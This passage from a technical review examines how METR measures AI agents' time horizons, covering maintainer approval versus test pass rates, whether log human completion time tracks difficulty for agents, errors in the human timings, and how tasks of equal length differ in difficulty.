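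A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still on average 24 percentage points below the pass rates on the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

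METR then tried a lower standard, counting a solution as a success if the maintainers judged it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human solutions met this standard, but the AI models' adjusted scores were again roughly half of their test scores. METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on the models' abilities. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might fix many of the faults.

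A gap of this size would shorten a time horizon considerably. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks of a given length and reviewers accept half of that work, its success rate falls to 30%. With a slope of 0.8, as in the invented example, this is equivalent to dividing the horizon by 4.8, or losing about ten months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every length, the agent's success rate could never exceed 50%, and its 50% horizon might not exist.

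The effect on the trend is less clear, but there is weak evidence that the gap between test scores and adjusted approval rates is growing. Adjusted approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

Human grading also adds noise. In the side study on METR's codebase, maintainers' grades had correlations of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for outside contractors' grades. A single pass mark for acceptance can also hide progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the approval rate in the larger study hardly rose, but many solutions went from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. A single pass mark counts both kinds of solution as failures, while a graded response model with separate levels for passing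 the tests and being acceptable would show the improvement.

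## Whether human time measures difficulty for agents

By using log human time as difficulty, METR's equation assumes that the average difficulty of tasks for agents is a straight-line function of it:

average difficulty = a + b × log t, with b > 0

The constants a and b only set the zero and the unit of the scale, so METR can use 0 and 1.

This formula combines two claims, which Nguyen and Fithian call predictiveness and comparability. Predictiveness means that human time helps to predict whether an agent will succeed. Comparability means that equal ratios of human time correspond to equal increases in difficulty, so difficulty rises as much from three minutes to 30 as from 30 minutes to five hours. Predictiveness can hold without comparability. For example, if difficulty rose with the square of log time, human time would predict difficulty perfectly, but each doubling of time would add more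 difficulty than the last.

Nguyen and Fithian use "capability anchoring" to mean putting abilities on an outside scale. They test only two of its requirements, predictiveness and comparability, and assume the rest: that the tasks represent the work of interest, that one ability per agent and one difficulty per task are enough to predict success, and that the outside measurement is accurate and means the same thing for every task.

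The definition of the time horizon requires only that success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR's estimates also assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human completion time. If that assumption is wrong, some estimates will be off, and a doubling of the horizon will correspond to different increases in difficulty at different points on the chart.

### Learning difficulty without a stopwatch

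Liu and colleagues found that a straight line in log human time accounted for 81% of the variation in the learned difficulties. They had expected a linear relationship before fitting one, reasoning that if AI capability grows exponentially, ability on the log-odds scale rises steadily with calendar time. METR had found that the logarithm of the horizon also rises steadily, so ability and log horizon should be proportional. This argument adds little support, because METR's trend already assumes that difficulty is linear in log human time. The regression is better evidence for that assumption, since the difficulties were learned without using human times.

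Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of the possible pairs of AI model and task. To see whether the gaps mattered, they deleted 70% of those results and estimated the task difficulties again. The new estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the old ones.

They also used the line to predict human times on other benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, annotators had sorted 500 software problems into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the predicted times rose from band to band. On the Cybench tasks that at least one AI model had solved, 92% of predictions were within a factor of two of the first human team's solve time. The correlation was weaker than on METR's tasks, with an R² of 0.45.

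All this evidence supports predictiveness, at least for software and security tasks. It supports comparability less, because a straight line can fit well over the nearly 17 doublings that the TH1 tasks span even if the true relation bends somewhere in the middle.

### The flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian looked for such a bend in results from 26 agents on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Their Model 1 replaces log time in the shared-slope fit with a flexible function f:

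log-odds = α_agent − β f(log t_task)

The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that is made of short pieces and can level off but never fall. Nguyen and Fithian fix its two ends so that f equals log time for the shortest and longest tasks. All agents share one f, so it converts human time into difficulty for agents in general. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each agent, which predicted no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the agents did not share a curve.

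Their Model 2 is an explanatory item response model, which also gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log t_task) + family effect + task effect

The two effects average zero, and their typical size can vary with human time. A family effect makes all the tasks in a family, such as the crosswords, harder or easier than their human times suggest. Model 2 also allows repeated runs at a task to agree more often than independent runs would. It calculates a horizon by averaging over the possible difficulties of a new task. The fitting procedure estimates the difficulties and abilities, then updates f, and repeats these two steps.

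The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. For agents, a half-hour task in METR's suite is on average barely harder than a two-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 with each doubling of human time between 2 and 32 minutes, and by 1 with each doubling outside that range. If a 2-minute task has difficulty 0, the horizons are as follows.

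| Agent's ability | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 minute |
| 0 | 2 minutes |
| 0.2 | 8 minutes |
| 0.4 | 32 minutes |
| 1.4 | 1.1 hours |
| 4.4 | 8.5 hours |

A gain of 0.4 in ability raises the horizon from two minutes to 32, but the next sixteenfold increase requires a gain of 4. Horizons between two and 32 minutes are also hard to measure, because an error of 0.1 in ability doubles or halves them. Above 32 minutes, the same error changes the horizon by only about 7%.

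Nguyen and Fithian also plot success rates against release date for tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If human time predicts success well, the curves should be far apart. The curves for four and 15 minutes are close together, so within that range human time is a weak predictor of which tasks an agent can do.

They do not explain the flat stretch. All of METR's tasks between two and 30 minutes come from HCAST, so the cause may be the particular tasks in that collection rather than something general about software work.

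### Predicting results on unseen task families

A flexible curve always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian compared predictions on new tasks. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. Because each family stayed in one group, results on a small crossword, for example, could not inform predictions for a large one.

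They scored the predictions in four ways, with lower scores being better:

| Score | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result | A failure after a prediction of 80% success costs 1.61 |
| Brier score | Squared gap between the prediction and the result | The same failure costs 0.64 |
| Elementary score at 50% | Counts results on the wrong side of the 50% horizon | A failure below the horizon or a success above it costs 0.5 |
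| Elementary score at 80% | Does the same for the 80% horizon | A failure below the horizon costs 0.8, a success above it 0.2 |

The elementary scores depend only on the horizons, so they test the numbers METR publishes more directly than the other two scores do. A single success level gives a noisy score, so Nguyen and Fithian averaged over levels within five percentage points of each target. They calculated each score with three weightings, for a total of 12 metrics: equal weight for every task, equal weight for every task family, and METR's compromise between the two.

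Models 1 and 2 scored better than the shared-slope straight line on all 12, and that line scored better than METR's standard fit on 11. The 12 results all come from the same runs, so they are not independent confirmations. For most individual agents, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Much of the gain came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Their 50% horizons changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest agents, the straight line and both flexible models gave nearly the same success curves. The flat stretch therefore affects the horizons of agents from around the time of GPT-4 but gives little reason to revise the latest ones.

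The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes also limits what the good fit in Liu and colleagues can show. On their line, a 30-minute task is about 3.3 units harder than a two-minute task, while Nguyen and Fithian find almost no difference. The stretch covers only about four of the 17 doublings in human time, so fitting a straight line through it reduces overall accuracy only slightly. The data also differ, because Liu and colleagues used the older suite and counted an AI model as solving a task if it passed at least half of its runs. Nguyen and Fithian provide the stronger test of whether the relationship is a straight line, because they fitted both a line and a curve and checked them on task families not used in the fitting. Together, the two analyses suggest that log human time is a good guide to difficulty on METR's tasks, and that equal ratios of human time correspond to roughly equal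 increases in difficulty, except between two and 30 minutes.

### Horizons as abilities written in minutes

Nguyen and Fithian then compared METR's published horizons with the abilities from Model 2, which they call Rasch abilities because all agents share one slope. They converted each ability to minutes with the formula

2^(u + v × ability)

and chose the constants u and v to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996. Model 2's own time horizons were visibly further from METR's figures.

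The reason is the last step of the calculation. With a straight line, log h is α/β. Model 2 must also convert the ability back into human time by inverting the curve f, which stretches differences between agents where f is flat. The formula with u and v omits this step. An agent's ability depends on its results at every task length, so a bend between two and 30 minutes hardly affects it. The two constants can shift and stretch the scale but cannot straighten a bend, so they do not explain the close match.

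METR's standard fit may estimate ability better than it estimates time. If an agent's published horizon is eight minutes, its position relative to other agents is probably about right, but the task length at which it succeeds half the time could be quite different from eight minutes. Nguyen and Fithian would not call this number a time horizon if the true curve bends, though they think it may still be a useful measure of ability. The match is specific to this suite and would not have held if the departure from the straight line had been larger.

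Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, found that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises almost in a straight line with the share of tasks an agent completes. The horizon doubles with about every six additional percentage points. This is roughly the expected rate if the tasks were spread evenly over 17 doublings, since each doubling would then contain about 6% of them. In a Rasch model where every agent attempts every task, the number of successes contains all the information about ability, so any reasonable estimate of ability will follow it closely.

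### Tasks outside METR's suite

Human time may predict success less well in other kinds of work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied 6,648 work tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They had GPT-5 write realistic examples of each task, and five AI models from a pool of 41 answered each one. People with experience in the occupation estimated how long the task would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

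Across more than 60,000 ratings, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, a slope of 0.12 in natural logarithms. At this slope, an AI model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length would succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. At METR's average slope of 0.87, it would succeed at 17% of the longer tasks.

The slope also varied between occupations. In 11 of 22 job families, including legal work and healthcare support, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero. Even in computer and mathematical jobs, the family closest to METR's tasks, it was only 0.13.

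They considered several explanations for the gap. When they fitted METR's data, they got a slope of 0.47. This is below METR's average, probably because a single curve for agents of very different abilities is flatter than the curve for any one of them. Leaving out the shortest tasks lowered the slope only to 0.43. In their own data, fitting each AI model separately did not generally make the slopes steeper. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the slope, but by their calculation the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

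They think the kind of task is a more likely cause, and they describe a mechanism that would produce different slopes. Suppose a task contains N steps that must all go right, and that N grows with human time as t^γ. An agent can get through some number of steps before its first fatal error, and this number varies from attempt to attempt. If its logarithm follows a logistic distribution with spread s, then

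log-odds of success = constant − (γ/s) × log t

The slope is steep when longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on one another, and shallow when they are mostly collections of separate small tasks or just take people a long time to type. On this account, longer tasks in METR's flat stretch would add few new ways to fail.

The design of the survey may also have made long tasks easier. Each task description had to include all the necessary information in about 150 words, and answers could not exceed 700 words. A job may take days at work because someone has to find the information, use several programs and talk to colleagues, and the survey removed most of this. Inconsistent ratings would flatten the slope further. The results are good evidence that time is a weak guide to success on short written answers, but weaker evidence about agents that carry out the whole job.

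There are exceptions within software too. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with AI models' success. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, does not know why, since price should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours. METR also found only a weak relation between human time and models' success on questions about videos.

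When the slope is this shallow, a horizon can be misleading even if the logistic curve fits well. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best AI models in the survey went from about 60% to 70% success on tasks of an hour and a half. That gain multiplies the horizon by about 43 with a slope of 0.12, compared with 1.7 with METR's average slope. Because of the shallow slope, Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of only 2.7 months, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates at a fixed task length.

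### Whether equal steps exist at all

Even if difficulty followed log human time perfectly, it would not be clear how much more capable an agent becomes each time the length of the tasks it can do doubles. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has an interval scale, on which every one-unit step is the same increase. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Human time is a good scale for time, but an agent that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable.

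Lewis illustrates the problem with two successive versions of Claude Opus. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in computing combined. Lewis acknowledges that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that the estimates are very uncertain. But any quantity that keeps doubling gains more in its latest doubling than it did in all the time before, so the same odd conclusion would follow at other points on the chart.

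Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids it, and Lewis suggests why the logarithm might be the more natural scale:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − human ability)

A task slightly beyond someone's ability takes them much longer, and one far beyond it can take weeks of study. Psychologists often use models of this form for response times. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from METR's codebase. On this view, the ability of AI models rises roughly in a straight line, and horizons grow exponentially because human times spread out as tasks get harder. The formula also supports METR's assumption that difficulty for agents is a straight-line function of log human time, provided that tasks are difficult for agents and people in about the same way.

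Lewis, though, argues that the logarithm does not solve the deeper problem. In a Rasch model, a unit of ability has a fixed meaning, because it adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every task. He calls this "the right ruler for the wrong thing", since it measures success on benchmark tasks, and the same gain there could bring a large or a small improvement in real software engineering. The unit also depends on the assumed logistic curve. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well but spaces the AI models differently. Without an assumption about the curve's shape, the results can only rank the models.

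A horizon can be useful without measuring capability in equal steps. METR describes it as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people. Kwa considers the doubling time, and the date at which the trend reaches one month of human work, more important than any single horizon. Such a forecast is about task length, and people can later check whether it came true. A commenter on Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that temperature scales are also partly a convention. Thermometers that work on different principles agree only at the points where they have been calibrated to agree, and scientists judge a scale by whether it helps predict things they care about.

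This reply works for forecasts of task length, but it does not justify treating the release that adds more minutes to the horizon as the bigger advance in capability. Lewis also objects that forecasting when horizons will reach a month leaves open what a month-long horizon would mean in practice. He accepts that the ability to do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but he finds the observed link between horizons and productivity loose.

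Forecasts of task length also depend on how difficulty rises with human completion time beyond the tasks METR has used. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relation between the two should continue past 30 hours. If the curve flattened there, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little gain in ability. If it steepened, horizons could stall while agents kept improving. A fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal either change.

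## Errors in the human times

Even if difficulty rose linearly with log human time, METR would still need to know how long each task takes people. The standard fit treats the recorded time as exact. METR's confidence intervals also leave out error in the recorded times, because the resampling draws new task families, tasks and runs but keeps each task's recorded time.

### How far off a recorded time can be

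METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Only about half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, so a task's length may depend on just two people's times.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry measured how much human completion times vary. He assumed that each successful attempt takes the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated the spread of that factor from tasks that several people had completed. The factor's natural logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.78. To check the researchers' estimates, he used tasks that had both an advance estimate and timings from successful attempts. The corresponding standard deviation was 1.05.

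Taking the geometric mean of n attempts divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, which gives the following errors.

| Source of the human time | Standard deviation of the log | 80% of errors are within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| A researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

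For 29% of the TH1.1 tasks, the human time is only an estimate, which is less reliable than a single measured time. If a task really takes two hours, one estimate in five would be below 31 minutes or above 7.7 hours.

The estimates may be worse than the table suggests. In an online comment, Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. That would imply a standard deviation of about 1.3. Both comparisons cover only tasks that somebody finished, but METR sometimes uses an estimate because nobody succeeded, and the length of such a task is probably harder to guess.

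For TH1.1, METR revised the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept from TH1, and in 13 of these cases the task itself stayed the same.

### Leaving out failed attempts

METR excludes failed attempts when estimating a task's length because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, as Kwa explains in METR's note on the limitations of time horizons. But a person who works for eight hours without finishing provides some evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can account for this evidence.

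Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in three, and a third gives up after eight. The successful times average 2.5 hours. In the simplest survival model, anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in each further hour, and the estimated average completion time is the total time worked divided by the number of successes, which here is 13 / 2, or 6.5 hours. That estimate is probably too long if the third person gave up out of boredom, and 2.5 hours is probably too short if the task was too hard for them.

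The exclusion also makes the comparison between agents and people uneven, because an agent's failures lower its success rate while people's failures are left out. A "two-hour task" takes two hours for the people who complete it, but others with similar qualifications may not complete it at all. The effect is probably largest on hard tasks, where only the most able people finish and set the recorded time.

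### Contractors and maintainers

A task's human time depends on whom METR times, and more timings would not settle who that should be. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers of METR's code on a small set of real issues from that codebase. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes could therefore count as a task of anywhere from 50 minutes to three hours if METR timed contractors instead.

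The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. This supports using contractors as the reference group, since agents, like contractors, start without knowledge of the project.

The human times also depend on smaller choices. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hires. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would increase the average task's human time by about 25%.

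### How noise flattens the slope

Random errors in the human times do not simply cancel out. Let x be the logarithm of a task's true length and w the recorded value, so that w = x + u, where u is an error with an average of zero that is unrelated to x. Suppose that an outcome y falls in a straight line with the true value:

y = a − βx

An analyst who has only w fits a line of y against w. Its slope is the covariance of y and w divided by the variance of w. The error u is unrelated to y, so the covariance is still −β × var(x). The variance of w, however, is var(x) + var(u). The line therefore falls at the rate

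fitted slope = β × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

Random errors in the human times flatten the fitted slope, an effect called regression dilution. In linear regression, the true slope is multiplied by the variance of the true log times divided by the total variance of the measured log times. If the true log times have a standard deviation of 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, this fraction is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. A true slope of 0.8 then appears as 0.64. The formula is only an approximation for logistic regression, but the curve flattens in the same way.

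Noise also changes the horizons. Among tasks with the same recorded length, the true lengths are on average closer to the middle of the suite. In the invented suite, their average distance from the middle on the log scale is the same fraction, 0.8, of the recorded distance. Suppose the middle of the suite is 30 minutes and an agent's true horizon is four hours, or eight times as long. The fitted curve crosses 50% at a recorded length of 8^(1/0.8), or about 13.5, times 30 minutes, so the published horizon would be 6.7 hours.

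An agent with a true 50% horizon of 30 minutes would keep that horizon, but the flatter slope would lower its 80% horizon from 5.3 minutes to 3.4. Noise in the human times therefore tends to make the strongest agents' 50% horizons too long. It also tends to make 80% horizons too short, except those above the middle of the suite.

### Why the longest recorded times tend to be too long

A task can have a very long recorded time because it takes that long or because someone overestimated the time. Suppose a suite has 80 tasks that take four hours and 20 that take 16 hours. Half of the recorded times are correct, a quarter are four times too long and a quarter are four times too short. Of the 30 tasks recorded at 16 hours, 10 take that long, and the other 20 are four-hour tasks with overestimated times.

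A task's time is as likely to be overestimated as underestimated, but short tasks outnumber long ones. An agent that solves many of the 30 tasks estimated at 16 hours therefore appears to succeed at 16-hour work, even though most of those tasks take four hours.

Errors in the human times for long tasks made little difference for earlier agents. An agent with a one-hour horizon will probably fail a task whether it takes humans eight hours or 16, so its fitted curve barely depends on which figure METR uses. But Claude Opus 4.6, with a measured horizon of about 12 hours, solves many of the long tasks whose lengths are most doubtful because few have human timings.

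### Estimating the horizon without noise

Nobody can remove the errors from the recorded times, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. Barry used this idea in his note for METR, with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It has four steps:

1. Set the existing noise. Barry used a variance of 0.78² / n for a task with n successful attempts and 1.05² for an estimated one. He assumed no noise for the SWAA tasks, which METR timed in a different way.
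2. Add extra noise with k times the existing variance, for several values of k. Barry created 200 altered datasets for each value and fitted the horizon in each one.
3. Fit a curve to the results. He assumed that the new horizon divided by the original one equals e^(ck), and estimated c.
4. Extend the curve to k = −1. The total variance is 1 + k times the original, so this is the point with no noise. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by e^(−c).

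For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. On the same fitted curve, doubling the noise variance would raise the 50% horizon to almost 19 hours. For agents before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction had little effect on 50% horizons but consistently raised 80% horizons.

The correction is very uncertain because it extends a curve into a region with no data. When Barry added as much noise as he thought the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. He concluded that the strongest agents' horizons might need to be reduced by about 30% to correct for noise, but he could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

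With one slope shared by all agents, the correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The standard and shared-slope fits gave horizons several hours apart before the correction and 13 minutes apart after it, which suggests that noise caused much of the difference.

As a simpler check, Barry also capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by 10–15%. He chose eight hours because he thought several tasks do take at least that long. The cap corrects extreme overestimates but not errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

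Some horizons stayed above eight hours even with the cap. Barry takes this as a sign that a few greatly exaggerated task lengths did not cause the long horizons. But the horizons above eight hours are extrapolations of the fitted curve, because the capped data has no tasks that long.

### Counting the failures

Another reanalysis gives a reason to raise the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times, accounting for the small number of attempts per task, the tasks no human completed, and the failed attempts METR leaves out.

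Including the uncertainty in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. The increase was modest, probably because the choice of tasks had already made the intervals wide. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, as expected if a failure is evidence that an estimate of the task's length based only on successful attempts is too short.

This result is compatible with Barry's because the two analyses correct different errors. SIMEX corrects for random errors around the true length, while counting failures changes the average length itself. If both corrections applied in full and could be multiplied together, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about 10 to 11 hours, close to the published figure. This calculation is crude, but it shows why Barry's lower number is not necessarily the better estimate.

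ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, which moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The natural logarithm of 2.3 is 0.83, close to the 0.78 that Barry measured for a single attempt. Such an error could arise if METR's contractors were all unusually fast or slow, and timing more of the same people would not reveal it.

### Why the trend moves less than the horizons

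Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. If every human time is too long by a factor of two, every horizon is too long by the same factor, so the line moves up but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same.

Random errors affect the slope, but they are small compared with the range of task lengths. If the recorded lengths were spread evenly over 17 doublings, their natural logarithms would have a variance of about 11.6. If we use Barry's figures and assume two successful attempts for each timed task outside SWAA, the average noise variance in TH1.1 would be about 0.45. The dilution fraction would then be 0.96, so noise would make the doubling time only about 4% too short.

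Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the human times by multiplying each task's length by a random factor, based on the observed variation in people's times. METR reports that the extra noise had minimal impact on their results.

Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more serious. Suppose one-minute tasks are recorded correctly, but the true length of longer tasks, in minutes, is the recorded length to the power 1.1. A task recorded at eight hours would really take almost 15. Every doubling on METR's scale would then be 1.1 real doublings, and the true doubling time would be 9% shorter than the published one. Even this large error has a limited effect on a trend that covers the whole range of task lengths.

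Over shorter periods, the effect can be much larger. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so a systematic error in their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose such an error doubled Opus 4.5's horizon to 5.3 hours, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour was correct. Correcting the error would reduce the number of doublings between the two models from 2.4 to 1.4 and make the doubling time for that period 70% longer. The number of doublings since GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, would fall only from about 13 to 12.

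SWE-bench Verified may provide a real example. Its annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that their contractors took longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest problems. Estimates that are too short in this way lower the horizons of weaker AI models most, which makes progress look faster. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' estimates may explain the difference.

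The human times in METR's suite could be biased in either direction. If the longest estimates are too high, recent progress has been slower than the chart shows. If stronger people worked on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the easy ones, and progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this second bias and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

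The human times for the longer tasks in TH2 will be harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and human timing for the update in a separate appendix.

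## Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, tasks of the same length could differ greatly in difficulty for agents. METR rates all five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1 at eight hours. According to Barry's March 2026 note for METR, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in every run of one task, half the runs of another, a quarter of the runs of each of two more, and none of the runs of the last. METR's equation gives all five the same difficulty, so it predicts the same success rate for each.

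### Half of the tasks or half of the runs

An agent with a two-hour horizon might always succeed at half of all two-hour tasks and always fail at the other half, or it might have an even chance on each one. METR says the truth is "somewhere in between" and gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

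If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them. The actual figure was about two thirds, so its success on a two-hour task depends heavily on which task it is. This matters to anyone who can rerun the agent after a failure, because four more attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time on a task with a 50% success rate, but none on a task that the agent always fails.

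METR's standard fit cannot distinguish the two extremes. In both cases the agent succeeds in half of all runs on two-hour tasks, and the fit uses only the success rate at each task length.

### A random term for difficulty

To let tasks of the same length differ, an analyst can add a random term to the standard fit's difficulty:

difficulty = log t + ε

For each task, ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The task is as hard for agents as an ordinary task (ε = 0) that is e^ε times as long. For example, a one-hour task is as hard as an ordinary 4.5-hour task if ε = 1.5, and as an ordinary 13-minute task if ε = −1.5.

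The evidence about ε comes mainly from comparing agents. An agent that unexpectedly fails a task may have a particular weakness, but if most agents fail it, including some that succeed at much longer tasks, the task itself is probably hard.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted a model with a random term of this kind, mainly to compare possible trends in horizons. He found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a task 4.7 times as long, and that at two standard deviations the factor is about 22. He also found a cluster of very short tasks that were much easier than their lengths implied. He thinks human times of a few seconds contain almost no information about difficulty.

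When the model includes a random term ε, an agent has two success rates at each task length. The typical success rate is its chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, where ε = 0. The averaged success rate, which Moss calls "marginal", is its mean chance of success over all tasks of that length.

To see why these differ, suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, and tasks come in three equally common kinds, with ε equal to −1.5, 0 and 1.5.

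| Human time | Easy task | Typical task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% | 80% | 47% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 50% | 18% | 50% |

At 30 minutes, the agent's success rate is already close to 100%, so the easy task raises it by only 15 percentage points, while the hard task lowers it by 33 points. At two hours the gain and the loss are equal, so the average stays at 50%.

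### How averaging flattens the curve

When ε varies continuously, the averaged success rate at length t is the mean, over all values of ε, of

σ(β × (log h − log t − ε))

Here β is the conditional slope, which describes how fast success falls with length among tasks that share the same ε. The averaged curve is flatter. Its slope is approximately

averaged slope = β / √(1 + 0.346 β² s²)

The formula relies on the fact that the logistic curve closely resembles the cumulative curve of a normal distribution. When two independent normal variables are added, their variances add, so a wider spread of difficulties stretches the curve sideways.

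With β = 1 and s = 1.5, the averaged slope is 1 / √1.78, or about 0.75. The typical 80% horizon is h/4, while the averaged one is h × (1/4)^(1/0.75), or about h/6.3. The averaged curve is not exactly logistic, and averaging numerically gives a slightly shorter 80% horizon of h/6.8. For the agent with a two-hour horizon, the numerically averaged 80% horizon is 18 minutes, compared with a typical one of 30 minutes.

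| Human time | Typical success rate | Averaged success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 27% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 11% |

Some long tasks are easy for agents, which raises the average success rate on long tasks. This also makes the agent's risk of failure per hour of human time seem to decline as tasks get longer, which affects the shape of the success curve.

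The 50% horizon stays the same only because the spread is symmetric. If a tenth of tasks at every length were impossible for agents and the remaining tasks of each length were equally difficult, an agent would need a 56% success rate on the possible tasks to succeed at half of all tasks. With a slope of 1, the 50% horizon would fall by a fifth and the 80% horizon by half. There would be no 95% horizon, because the agent could not succeed at more than 90% of tasks at any length.

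High-reliability horizons depend on how often a suite includes unusually hard tasks. In its note on the limitations of time horizons, METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. With less variety, the suite could miss the kind of task that an agent would fail in real use.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, but they tend to make the strongest agents' 50% horizons too long as well. The random term is independent of recorded length and does not cause this bias. An analyst who wants the averaged success rate should correct for errors in the human times but keep the flattening from real differences in difficulty.

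### How Nguyen and Fithian average over difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian's definition of a time horizon averages over tasks of equal length. They define an agent's success curve as its expected success rate on a task drawn at random from those that take humans a given time.

In their Model 2, tasks of the same length vary in difficulty around the flexible curve f, and the variance is the sum of one term for the task family and one for the individual task.

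To find the averaged success rate at a given length, they integrate the agent's success rate over this distribution. The integral has no simple formula, so they approximate it by quadrature, a weighted average of the success rates at a few chosen difficulties. A three-point version gives a weight of 2/3 to the success rate at the mean difficulty and 1/6 each to the rates at √3 standard deviations above and below it. For the agent in the table and a 30-minute task, these rates are 80%, 23% and 98%, and their weighted average is 73.5%. The accurate figure is 72.9%.

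Nguyen and Fithian then search numerically for the human time at which the average equals 50% or 80%. Because Model 2's spread is symmetric around f, averaging doesn't change the 50% horizon, which is still the length at which the agent has a 50% chance of completing a typical task, but it does change the 80% horizon.

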